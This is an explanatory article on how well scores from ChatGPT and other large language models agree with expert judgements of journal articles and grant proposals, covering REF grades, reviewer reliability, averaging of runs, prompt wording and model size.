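# Using ChatGPT and similar models to score academic writing: how well the scores agree with expert judgement

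## What is being scored, and what the scores are compared with

Large language models, of which ChatGPT is the best known, are computer systems trained on very large amounts of text that write text in reply to a request. Since 2024 researchers have been asking such models to grade academic writing. They give the model an article or a research proposal, describe a marking scale, and take a quality score from its reply, which is a single number for the text's overall merit. They then compare the score with human experts' judgements of the same text. How well the two agree depends a good deal on which texts and experts the researchers chose, and on what they count as agreement.

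Most of the studies involve one of three tasks. Many grade published articles and usually compare the model's scores with grades from a national research assessment. Others try to predict how reviewers will treat a manuscript submitted to a journal or conference, and compare the model's scores with the reviewers' scores or with the decision to accept or reject. Fewer studies score grant proposals, because funders usually keep failed applications and their reviews confidential. Researchers who do obtain them can compare the model's scores with those of the reviewers or of the panel that recommends what to fund.

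The demand for automated scores comes largely from a shortage of willing reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites a private communication that academics turn down nine of every ten review requests from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding in the UK. Those who accept need time, and the delay can make a project less valuable or an urgent one impossible to fund. Much of the effort also goes into proposals that fail. Research assessment also requires a lot of reviewing. The UK's 2021 exercise covered 185,594 pieces of work. With two assessors per piece, a thousand assessors would each have about 370 to read.

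### The Research Excellence Framework

That exercise, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), supplies the scale for much of the work on published articles. It is a periodic expert assessment of research in UK universities and influences how the government's block grant for research is divided. According to REF 2021's *Guide to the REF results* (2022), 157 institutions took part. They sorted their research into 34 Units of Assessment, which are subject groups such as Chemistry or Philosophy, and each institution's entry in a unit is called a submission. Outputs, mostly publications, made up 60% of a submission's result. The rest came from the effects of the research outside universities (25%) and the research environment (15%). The guidance for the next exercise, REF 2029 (2025), as revised in January 2026, puts outputs at 55%.

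Assessors grade each output from 1* to 4*. 4* is for "world-leading" work, 3* for work that is internationally excellent but short of the highest standards, 2* for work recognised internationally and 1* for work recognised nationally. Work that is weaker, or that fails the REF's definition of research, is unclassified. The geographical words are misleading. According to REF 2021's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019), they refer to standards of quality, not to where a study took place or who read it. A first-rate history of one English parish can therefore earn 4*.

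Every grade is based on originality, significance and rigour. Originality is how far a work makes an important and innovative contribution to knowledge in its field, for instance through new findings, methods or arguments. Significance is the influence the work has had, or could have, on scholarly thought, policy or practice. Rigour covers intellectual coherence and the soundness of the concepts, sources, analyses and methods. The panels add descriptions for their own disciplines. In the physical sciences and engineering, a 4* paper might set an agenda or found a new paradigm, a 2* paper might make an incremental advance, and a 1* paper is useful but unlikely to have more than minor influence. Panels may not use journal impact factors. Assessors therefore have to know the earlier work in the field and guess how the field will develop, neither of which they can learn fully from the text.

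Thelwall (2024), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, chose these criteria for his first test of ChatGPT because they are public and unusually explicit, so a researcher can give a model nearly the same instructions that the human assessors had. But researchers cannot get the REF grades for individual outputs. Two assessors from the relevant unit normally agree on a grade for each output, but REF 2021 published only a profile of each submission, showing the percentage of outputs at each star level. The REF team destroyed the individual grades once the profiles were complete because, according to REF 2021's *FAQs*, a score for a person's work is personal data and should be kept no longer than its purpose requires. Some researchers objected, including Chris Chambers, a neuroscientist at Cardiff University who also studies how science works. He complained in Research Professional News'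 *Research England cites legal reasons for deleting scores given to individual outputs* that the deletion had weakened the evidence for designing the next exercise.

Only the departmental average remains. A department with 40% of its outputs at 4*, 45% at 3*, 12% at 2* and 3% at 1* has an average of 3.22. The 1,878 submissions held about 99 outputs each, so the only public score for an article is typically the mean for a hundred or so outputs. A correlation with such means needs a statistical correction before it can be read as a correlation for single articles. Researchers who want expert grades for individual articles have to find or make them some other way, as Thelwall did by grading 51 of his own articles.

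### Getting the order right and the grades wrong

A model can rank papers in the same order as experts but give them different scores. Suppose experts grade five papers using the whole REF scale, with unclassified counted as 0, and a model scores all five between 3.0 and 3.4.

| Paper | Experts' grade | Model's score | Experts' rank | Model's rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
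| B | 3 | 3.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 3.0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The model's scores for all five papers round to 3*, which matches the experts' grade only for B. On average, its scores differ from the experts' grades by about one and a half stars. It grades the papers very badly but ranks them almost as the experts do, with only A and B swapped.

Rank correlation measures this second kind of success. The usual version, Spearman's rho, runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). To calculate it, one squares the differences in rank and adds them up, multiplies the sum by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of papers, and subtracts the result from 1. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24), or 0.9. Another way to see the same thing is to count pairs. Five papers form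 ten pairs, and the model has the better paper ahead in nine of them. (When papers tie, they share the average of the ranks they would have filled, and rho is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.)

Thelwall gives a more extreme example using the ordinary correlation coefficient. If assessors gave every article 3* or 4*, and ChatGPT gave 1* to all the 3* articles and 2* to all the 4* ones, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every ChatGPT grade would be wrong.

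The narrow band in the worked example is score compression, a model's tendency to give nearly all texts similar scores, which is common in practice. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) used several open-weight models to score 2,267 UKRI proposals from 2023 on a six-point scale. A funder can download such models and run them on its own computers, which keeps confidential texts private. The best of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave average scores of 4.6 to 4.9 in the four funding calls, where the human reviewers averaged 4.1 to 4.4. The model's scores were also much less spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with more than 0.8 for the reviewers.

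Compression alone need not harm the order. In the five-paper example, one can subtract 3.2 from each of the model's scores, multiply by 10 and add 2. The scores become 3, 4, 2, 1 and 0, which are right for three papers and one star out for the other two. Compression also seems to do little harm when human markers bunch their scores, since the simulations in *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy* showed only a very small loss of accuracy when assessors scored too close to the mean. It does harm when it produces ties, because tied scores don't show which paper is better. The rescaling above was also possible only because the experts' mean and spread were already known, so somebody has to grade a sample by hand first.

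A useless system can still have respectable accuracy. In REF 2021 the panels judged 36% of outputs to be 4*, 47% to be 3*, 15% to be 2* and 2% to be 1*. A system that gave every output 3* would match the panels nearly half the time but could not put any two papers in order. This is one reason to prefer rank correlation. Sandström and Thelwall give a more practical one, which is that funders mostly need a ranking, because they fund proposals from the top down until the money runs out. They call the models' scores "essentially mostly wrong" but still find the rankings useful.

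The argument applies less well to the REF, where funding goes to outputs graded 3* or 4*, so the boundary between 2* and 3* matters. Even if a model ranked a department's papers perfectly, the department would still not know how many reached 3*. A high rank correlation is evidence that the scores could help sort papers, but it does not show whether they could be used as grades.

### Reliability, validity and the missing gold standard

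A score needs reliability and validity, not just a correlation, to count as a measure of quality. Reliability is the extent to which repeated scoring of the same text gives the same result, and validity is the extent to which the score measures what its users take it to measure. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* distinguishes two forms of reliability in human reviewers, which are agreement between different reviewers of one application and the consistency of one reviewer over time. Consistency over time has a direct counterpart in a model, because two runs (separate submissions of the same text to the model) can give different scores.

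Scores cannot be valid unless they are reliable. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, compare reviewing to taking a temperature twice in quick succession. A difference of 0.3 °C between the readings is acceptable, but a difference of 3 °C means the thermometer can't be trusted, whatever the cause. Reliable scores, however, are not necessarily valid. A computer can count the words in a paper with perfect reliability, but the count doesn't measure quality, even if longer papers happened to earn better grades in some field. A model's scores could likewise be consistent from run to run and correlate with expert grades because of some feature of the text that merely tends to accompany good work.

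There is no record of each text's true quality to compare the scores with. Thelwall and colleagues discuss this problem for grant proposals. Experts often disagree sharply, and in a field with rival schools a proposal's score may depend on whether the reviewer belongs to the applicant's school. Reviewers also tend to be harsher on topics they know well, so a proposal that no specialist reads has an advantage. The outcome of the research is not a reliable measure of a proposal's quality either, since it would be unfair to mark down a sensible vaccine proposal because the project ended over side effects that nobody could have foreseen. The usual solution is to average the opinions of several experts and let a panel of other experts weigh them. Thelwall and colleagues take this average as the closest practical approximation to a right answer, but concede that nobody can know how good it is.

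Some evidence suggests that expert judgement is a limited predictor of a project's later impact. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes two analyses of about 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. In the original analysis, a review score one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. The paper reports that a reanalysis traced this predictive power to the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where funders usually set the cutoff, the scores predicted almost nothing. Citations are also an imperfect measure, but a model that ranked the grants exactly as the reviewers did would have the same weakness.

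### How far experts agree with one another

If expert opinion is the standard, its reliability matters. Researchers usually express agreement between reviewers as the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same items, or as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from who read them. For a single reviewer, the two figures mean much the same thing.

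Sandström and Thelwall put the usual agreement between grant reviewers at 0.2 to 0.4. One of the two works they cite for this range, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel's *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (2010), is about journals. It pooled 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean agreement of 0.34. But large collections of grant reviews give similar figures, mostly in the lower half of that range. Jerrim and de Vries's *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (2020) examined 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to the UK's Economic and Social Research Council and found a correlation of only about 0.2. The figure in the UKRI study was similar, at 0.24. Hesselberg and colleagues found single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29 at four Norwegian funders, with 134,991 reviews in all. They also cite 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund, from the 23,414 ratings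 studied in Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel's *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (2012).

These correlations are low. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.2 will rank two proposals in the same order about 56% of the time, and at 0.4 about 63%, compared with 50% by chance. Such disagreement affects which applicants get funded. Jerrim and de Vries describe a 1981 American experiment in which new reviewers read 150 applications to the National Science Foundation and would have reversed the funding decision on about a quarter of them, compared with half if the decisions had been left to chance.

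Some of the low figures are partly due to which applications were studied. Reviewers find it easier to tell a strong proposal from a weak one than to separate two strong ones, and several early studies looked only at applications near the top. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes a reanalysis that used the full range and found reliabilities of 0.6 or more, though for the combined judgement of several reviewers. The same effect must also lower the correlations that models achieve on REF outputs, because 83% of those outputs earned one of the top two grades.

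Not all disagreement is error. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that reviewers bring different expertise, and that a panel in near-perfect agreement might consist of people too alike to notice what the others miss. Their results fit this view fairly well. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the topic disagreed with each other more than general panel members did, by about 15% of the average level of disagreement, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to disagree less.

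Averaging several reviewers' scores makes them more reliable. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), by the Spearman–Brown formula. At the Norwegian foundation with the lowest single-reviewer reliability, 0.18, each application had between four and five reviewers, and their average score had a reliability of 0.50. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the four funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

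All this limits the agreement that any model can reach. Low agreement between reviewers does impose an upper bound, as Sandström and Thelwall say, but the bound is higher than the agreement figure itself. If each reviewer's score combines a shared judgement with individual noise, and two reviewers correlate at 0.25, a model that captured the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with a single reviewer at 0.5, the square root of 0.25, because only one of the two scores now contains noise. Against the average of three reviewers, where part of the noise cancels out, it could reach about 0.71. The shared judgement would also include any prejudice that the reviewers had in common, and reproducing that prejudice would raise the model's correlation too.

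The same arithmetic makes it easy to overrate a model. If three reviewers' scores correlate at 0.25 with one another, and a model's scores also correlate at 0.25 with each reviewer's, the model is no better than an extra reviewer. Yet its scores would correlate at about 0.35 with the reviewers' average. The increase comes entirely from averaging, so comparing that 0.35 with the reviewers' 0.25 makes the model look better than the experts. A fair comparison correlates the model's scores with one reviewer's at a time.

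## How a score is obtained, and which settings change it

Most studies of published articles use a procedure that Thelwall developed for the REF scale. The researcher gives the model the REF's guidance as standing instructions, adds an article, and takes a score from the report the model writes. The researcher repeats this several times for each article and ranks the articles by their average scores. Researchers have tested most of these steps by changing one setting at a time. Some changes matter a good deal, and a few improve one model's results but worsen another's.

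### The standard procedure

The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, stays the same for every article in a field. It consists of the REF's advice to its own assessors, about a page and a half long, with a new opening that addresses the model as an academic expert. There are four versions, one for each of the REF's main panels. *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, 2024) prints the version for the arts and humanities panel, which also covers information science. This version instructs the model to give a score with detailed reasons, repeats the REF's definitions of the criteria and star levels, and then lists signs of each level, such as "a primary or essential point of reference" for 4*.

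The request that follows is short, usually a variant of "Score this journal article:" and then the title and abstract. Each article needs its own conversation. In his first test of ChatGPT, Thelwall began by uploading one article after another in the same conversation and got long runs of identical scores, apparently because the earlier articles influenced the later scores. The problem stopped when he opened a new conversation for each article.

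ChatGPT needs the text of a paper, not just a link to it. When Thelwall gave it the web address of a paper about Covid-19 and Twitter, it reviewed an unrelated paper on neural networks. When he gave it a title that broke off after "An experiment to", it made up the rest and graded the imaginary article 3*.

The model replies with several paragraphs on the article's originality, significance and rigour, and a program searches them for the score, which can appear anywhere. If the reply has separate scores for the three criteria but no overall one, the program averages them, and if it has a range such as 3* to 4*, the program takes the midpoint. When none of the program's rules works, a person reads the reply. Occasionally a reply contains no score, mostly when the model was given only a title, and that run is left out of the average. Extracting scores from untidy text is itself a research problem,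 and *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text* (2026) offers a shared dataset for studying it.

The researcher averages the scores from five to 30 runs and, to calculate a rank correlation, replaces the averages with ranks. Anyone who needs grades instead has to rescale the averages to spread them out. For GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT from 2024, Thelwall got the best fit to his grades for 51 of his own articles by multiplying the model's average by 2.05 and subtracting 3.4. This turns averages of 2.8 and 3.2 into 2.34 and 3.16. The converted scores still differed from his grades by half a star on average, compared with about 0.7 if every article got the mean grade. He fitted the formula to the same articles he tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

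### The abstract or the whole article

In July 2024, Thelwall tested whether ChatGPT scores articles better when it has the whole text. He used three versions of ChatGPT and the same 51 articles, with 30 runs for each combination. The full texts lacked tables, figures and references. The table shows each model's mean score and the rank correlation between its scores and his own grades.

| Model | Correlation, title and abstract | Correlation, full text | Mean score, title and abstract | Mean score, full text |
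|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.674 | 0.625 | 2.75 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.571 | 0.506 | 2.93 | 3.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.675 | 2.99 | 3.16 |

All three models gave higher scores when they had the full text, but they did not rank the articles more accurately. With titles alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo still reached a correlation of 0.43. With only 51 articles, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.8, so the advantage of abstracts in the first two rows could be due to chance, and GPT-4o shows no real difference.

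Other tests also found no benefit from full texts. Zhou, Chen and Yu's *Is LLM a Reliable Reviewer?* (2024), as Thelwall describes it, compared GPT-3.5's scores with reviewers' scores for papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2017. The correlation was 0.28 for abstracts and 0.09 for full texts. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared scores from ten combinations of model and input with a department's internal ratings of 58 information science articles. The choice of input made no statistically significant difference, and full texts again tended to raise ChatGPT's scores without improving the correlation.

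Having a model condense the full text does not solve the problem. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, used GPT-4o mini to score 232 submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Averaged over five scoring methods, the rank correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.33 when the model had the abstract and 0.18 when it had a 200- to 300-word model-written summary of the full paper.

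Nobody knows for certain why the extra text doesn't help. Thelwall suggests that an abstract focuses on the article's main contribution, while the full text obscures it with less relevant detail, such as the specifics of the methods. But human assessors need that detail to judge rigour, so it is doubtful that the scores reflect rigour at all. In practice, abstracts are cheaper to process and much easier to obtain in bulk, and the larger studies described below all rely on them.

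### Why averaging helps

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single score is therefore one random sample from the scores the model could give. Suppose the model has a 0.8 probability of giving each of two articles 3*, but otherwise gives the first 4* and the second 2*. A single run will usually score each article 3*. Over many runs, the averages approach 3.2 and 2.8, so the better article gets the higher score.

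Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, tested whether averaging several scores improves the results for models in general. They used 2,780 articles from the six Units of Assessment in health and life sciences. Thelwall, who is not an expert in any of the six fields, graded all the articles himself, and they used departmental averages as a second standard. In all 16 comparisons, the average of five scores had a higher rank correlation than a single score.

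How much averaging helps depends on how closely the runs agree. Let r₁ be the correlation between a single run and the experts' scores, and c the correlation between two runs. Averaging k runs does not change the covariance with the experts' scores, but the random differences between runs partly cancel out, so the variance of the average is only (1 + (k − 1)c)/k times the variance of a single run. Dividing the same covariance by a smaller standard deviation gives a higher correlation:

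r_k = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

As k grows, r_k approaches a ceiling of r₁/√c.

Thelwall's first test has the numbers needed to apply this formula, although his paper does not include the formula or the calculation below. Single runs of GPT-4 had an average correlation of 0.281 with his grades, and the average of 15 runs had a correlation of 0.509. (Both are ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.) The second figure is 1.81 times the first, and 1.81 squared is about 3.28. Setting 15/(1 + 14c) equal to 3.28 gives a c of about 0.26 and a ceiling of about 0.56. Thelwall also measured the agreement between runs directly and found a mean correlation of 0.245 over all 105 pairs. With that value for c, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.517 for 15 runs, very close to the 0.509 he observed.

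With the same numbers, two runs would give 0.35, five 0.44, ten 0.49 and 30 only 0.53. Five runs thus provide more than half of the possible gain. This fits Thelwall's study of settings, in which he tried up to 30 runs and concluded that five are enough for general purposes.

Averaging removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Errors the model makes every time remain, such as scoring too high or too low overall. In Thelwall's first test, ChatGPT's scores differed from his grades by an average of 0.802 stars, and averaging 15 runs did not change that figure.

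Repeating the scoring also does little when the runs already agree. If c is 0.9, even an unlimited number of runs raises the correlation by only about 5%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that graded student essays, comes close to this case. A single run already had a reliability of at least 0.80 for nine of the 12 models, and the audit concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Scores for academic papers seem to be less consistent. Huang and Zhou ran GPT-4o mini three times on all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions and found an intraclass correlation of 0.417 between runs.

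Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, makes runs agree more. But it also reduces the variation that averaging relies on. Thelwall tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 with GPT-4o mini, and none improved on the default of 1.

### Wording, instructions and worked examples

Repeating an identical request is wasteful if the model nearly always returns the same score. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested whether making small changes to the request would work better. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 27B scored each of 2,780 health and life science articles ten times with each of 58 versions of the request, for a total of more than 1.6 million requests.

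Trivial differences in wording affected how well the scores agreed with Thelwall's grades. Groups of requests telling Gemma 3 that it was scoring an article "based on the title and abstract" had average correlations of 0.17 to 0.23 with those grades, while most of the groups without that phrase reached 0.33 to 0.38. Asking for the lowest score that the article might get lowered the scores but also reduced the correlation. None of the requests produced a 1*.

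Allowing fractional scores raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.348 to 0.377. In one typical set of scores without fractions, Gemma 3 gave 3* to 2,643 articles, 2* to 102 and 4* to 35. When the request included "or a value between", the model used at least 14 different scores, and the chance that a repeated request would get a different score rose from about 3% to 29%. Thelwall's grades were nearly all whole numbers, so fractional scores could rarely match them exactly, but the fractions contained information that rounding would have removed.

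These lessons don't transfer reliably to other models. With GPT-4.1 mini, the wordings that had worked best for Gemma 3 tended to work worst. Fractions lowered the correlation, and mentioning the title and abstract raised it. Spreading the runs over several wordings is the safest approach, and it doesn't require a graded sample to find the best wording. With Gemma 3, ten runs with mixed wordings beat ten runs with a single typical wording by 0.01 to 0.05 in nearly every group. The reported gains for some other models are much larger. Llama 4 Scout, for example, averaged 0.19 for a single wording and reached 0.45 when all 58 were combined. But that compares one run with 58, so repetition alone may explain much of the increase.

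The standing instructions matter too. Thelwall tried seven versions with GPT-4o, and the full REF guidance did best. A short version that defined the star levels but did not ask for reasons did by far the worst. Longer instructions did not always do better. A single paragraph came second, and adding definitions to it made the results worse until the detailed signs of each level were added too.

Some instructions change the level of the scores but have little effect on their order. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) reports that guidance for area chairs, who oversee groups of reviewers at a conference, brought a model's scores closer to human ratings but hardly changed the rank correlation. Historical reference material combined with instructions to score lower brought the mean score closest to the human mean, but the rank correlation was lower.

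Worked examples are another common technique. Thelwall and Mohammadi put four graded articles from the same Unit of Assessment, one at each star level, before the article to be scored. This raised the correlation with Thelwall's grades in six of ten cases and with departmental averages in nine of ten. The examples did not generally lower the scores, although every set included a 1* article. Llama 4 Scout sometimes graded all five articles instead of one. Thelwall and Mohammadi suspect that the examples helped mainly because each run used a new selection, which gave a wider range of scores to average.

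A more radical change is to ask the model which of two papers is better instead of asking for a score. Huang and Zhou made about ten such comparisons per paper for their 232 conference submissions and turned the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.410 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.422 for a plain request for a score. The comparisons spread the papers more widely along the scale but did not bring their order closer to the reviewers' order.

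### Asking for probabilities and reading them directly

If averaging works because it gradually reveals how probable each score is, obtaining the probabilities directly should be quicker. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) tried two ways of doing this with GPT-4o mini on 96,800 REF articles. They ran each method five times and compared the results with departmental averages.

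Thelwall and Yang first asked the model for the percentage likelihood of each star level and used the replies to calculate a weighted average. For example, a reply of 10%, 20%, 35% and 35% gives 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.35, or 2.95. The results were much worse than those of the standard prompt. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies contained the same four figures, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. Nearly all gave 1* a 10% chance, although the model never awarded that score. For the articles with the usual four figures, more than 90% of the scores that the model actually gave were 3*, compared with the 40% likelihood stated in the replies. The percentages seem to be a stock answer that has little to do with the article.

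The second method calculates a weighted score from token probabilities instead of asking the model to describe its uncertainty. The researcher asks only for a score, and ChatGPT's programming interface returns the five most probable tokens at each point in the reply, with the logarithm of each one's probability. In one reply, the score token was "3", with a log probability of −0.00323, or a probability of 0.99678. The alternatives included "2" at 0.00317 and "4" at 0.00005. Weighting the three scores by these probabilities gives 2.997. In another reply, 3* had a probability of 82% and 4* had 18%, so the weighted score was 3.18. Both replies gave the article 3*, so the difference shows only in the weighted scores.

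The weighted scores had the highest correlation in 24 of the 34 Units of Assessment, and those 24 contained 98% of the articles. The improvement over the standard prompt was small, and in the arts and humanities the weighted scores had the highest correlation in only three of ten units. The improvement came from the probabilities, because without the weighting, scores from these short requests did worse than those from the standard prompt, which lets the model discuss the article first. Short replies also cost less. But the method works only where the provider reveals token probabilities, which Google did not do for Gemini at the time.

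In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, single scores from GPT-4.1 mini had an average correlation of 0.40 with Thelwall's grades across the 58 prompt wordings, and scores weighted by token probability had an average correlation of 0.49. Averaging all 58 runs raised both correlations to 0.52. Weighting therefore gave most of the improvement that averaging did, but it added nothing once all the runs were averaged, as one would expect if both methods recover the same information.

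### Larger and newer models

Thelwall and Mohammadi compared four sizes of Gemma 3, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training). The smallest did badly. The 4-billion version was often good enough, but its correlations were low in two of the six units, Biological Sciences and the one that covers public health. The 12-billion version worked in all six, so it is a safer minimum, although they tested no other family of models at the smallest sizes. The 12-billion version takes up about 8 gigabytes, so a funder or university could run it fairly cheaply on its own equipment.

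Models of around 30 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which run only on their companies' own servers. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had no clear advantage and took roughly five to ten times as long. Thelwall and Mohammadi think an abstract may offer too little to reason about. Small differences between models in this study mean little. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did better than the 27-billion version when both ran through Google's service, but the larger one did better when run on the researchers' own computers.

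Paying for a larger commercial model also improves the scores very little. *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) scored 107,212 REF articles five times with GPT-4o and five times with GPT-4o mini. The correlation with departmental averages was 0.420 for GPT-4o and 0.416 for GPT-4o mini, which had cost a twentieth as much in July 2024. GPT-4o had the higher correlation in 27 of the 34 units, so its advantage is fairly consistent, though tiny. Averaging the scores from both models gave 0.444, perhaps only because the average then contained ten scores instead of five.

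Newer models have not clearly done better either. On Thelwall's 51 articles, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched GPT-4o when both had the abstract. The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment on finance and accounting papers that had used GPT-4o. GPT-5 was stricter, scoring the finance papers 1.74 points lower for correctness on average, but the pattern of results was the same. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), GPT-5 performed best overall, but models with extra training for the task classified articles more accurately and agreed more closely with citation indicators.

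None of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026. Even Huang and Zhou, whose paper appeared in October 2026, relied mainly on GPT-4o mini, which was then more than two years old. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models. Stronger models will not help much if the abstract itself limits what anyone can infer about an article, which would explain the small differences between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. But stronger models may make better use of the whole article. GPT-4o was the only one of the three models in Thelwall's 2024 test that did practically as well with the full text as with the abstract. The most informative experiment would be to test whether a current model ranks articles better from their complete contents, including tables and figures, than from their abstracts.

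## Tests against expert scores for individual articles

Few researchers have had an expert score for every article they gave to a model. Because the REF destroyed its grades for individual articles, researchers have graded articles themselves, used ratings that a department made for internal use, or turned to websites where experts review finished work. All three sources allow comparison article by article, but they differ in how many articles they cover and how far the judges can be trusted.

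### One author's grades for his own work

Thelwall carried out the first published test of this kind in early 2024, using GPT-4. He chose open-access articles that he had written since 2019 and still held the copyright to, so that he could legally upload them. To widen the range of quality, he added some unpublished articles that he had either thought too weak to submit or given up on after a rejection. The 51 articles covered subjects such as citation analysis, gender and social media. He graded them all before testing any model on them. He tried to grade as a REF assessor would, and gave lower grades to some articles that he valued but that a journal had rejected.

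GPT-4 scored each article 15 times. Of the 765 scores, 509 were exactly 3*, 199 were 4* and only 19 were below 3*, although Thelwall had graded 27 of the 51 articles below 3*. Scores from a single run had a mean correlation of 0.281 with his grades, and only eight of the 15 correlations differed significantly from zero. Averaging each article's 15 scores raised the correlation to 0.509 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.69).

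Much of the correlation found in 2024 came from the weak articles. The correlation was 0.200 among the 34 articles that Thelwall had graded 2.5* or higher and 0.246 among the 24 graded 3* or higher. Neither differed significantly from zero. He concluded that ChatGPT could probably tell high-quality work from the rest but did poorly at finer distinctions.

GPT-4 may have been no worse at telling good articles apart than its overall result implies. A narrower range of quality lowers a model's correlation, as it does for human reviewers, even if the model is just as good at telling articles apart. The spread of Thelwall's grades is about a third smaller among the 34 articles than in the full set, and half as large among the 24. The standard formula for a restricted range predicts correlations of about 0.37 and 0.28 for these groups, and with so few articles, the observed values are compatible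 with both predictions. A department choosing between its 3* and 4* articles would still face the low correlation, whatever the cause.

Because the articles came from one author at one university, GPT-4 cannot have achieved its correlation by favouring some authors or universities over others. It also matters little if Thelwall overrates his own work, as he suspects most academics do, provided he overrates all of it about equally.

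The bigger problem is that the person who graded the articles also wrote them. Authors who think a study is important usually say so in the paper. After reading ChatGPT's reports, Thelwall concluded that most of their points about originality, significance and rigour came from the article's own claims. The correlation may therefore show only that GPT-4 can infer an author's opinion of his own work. Some of the unpublished articles had also never been through peer review, so they may have been less polished, which could have affected GPT-4's scores.

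For his study with Mohammadi, Thelwall graded 2,780 health and life science articles written by other people, which avoided self-assessment. He has published in four of the six fields but is an expert in none. They argue that an outsider like him can judge this kind of work fairly well because it rarely depends on abstract theory or mathematics and its importance is often clear from the abstract. But a non-specialist who relies on abstracts is using much the same evidence as the model, so the two could agree for reasons that a specialist would reject. The departmental averages provide some protection against this because they come from specialists, and they led to the same main conclusions.

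### Colleagues' ratings at Sheffield

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, from January 2026, used articles and judgements that were not the researchers' own. The Information School at the University of Sheffield periodically asks its staff for their best work to plan its next REF submission. Two colleagues review each item, and a management team then agrees a rating on a four-level scale. The ratings are private, so the researchers needed permission from the school and from each author. They excluded conference papers because they could not convert the formulae to plain text, which left 58 journal articles.

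In March 2025, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored every article 30 times from each of three inputs: the title and abstract, the full text, and the full text without references. Gemini also received the PDFs. All ten combinations of model and input had positive rank correlations with the school's ratings, and nine were significantly different from zero. GPT-4o had the three highest correlations, and Gemini's were generally weaker. The article-by-article scores imply ordinary correlations of between 0.5 and 0.6 for GPT-4o, with either abstracts or full texts, and about 0.3 for Gemini with full texts. The table shows the average scores used for these three correlations.

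| School's rating | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, title and abstract | Gemini 2.0 Flash, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 (lowest) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

With full texts, GPT-4o mainly separated the top two levels from the bottom two, but individual articles often did not fit this pattern. It gave one article that the school rated 2 an average score of 3.77, higher than the 3.17 it gave an article rated 4. Only three articles had the lowest rating, so the bottom row is weak evidence.

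Gemini hardly distinguished between articles. When it had the PDFs, 1,657 of its 1,740 scores were 3, so averaging them could do little to separate the articles. The PDFs were the only input with everything the human reviewers could see, including figures, yet they produced the third-lowest correlation of the ten. According to the study, this suggests that the scores are guesses.

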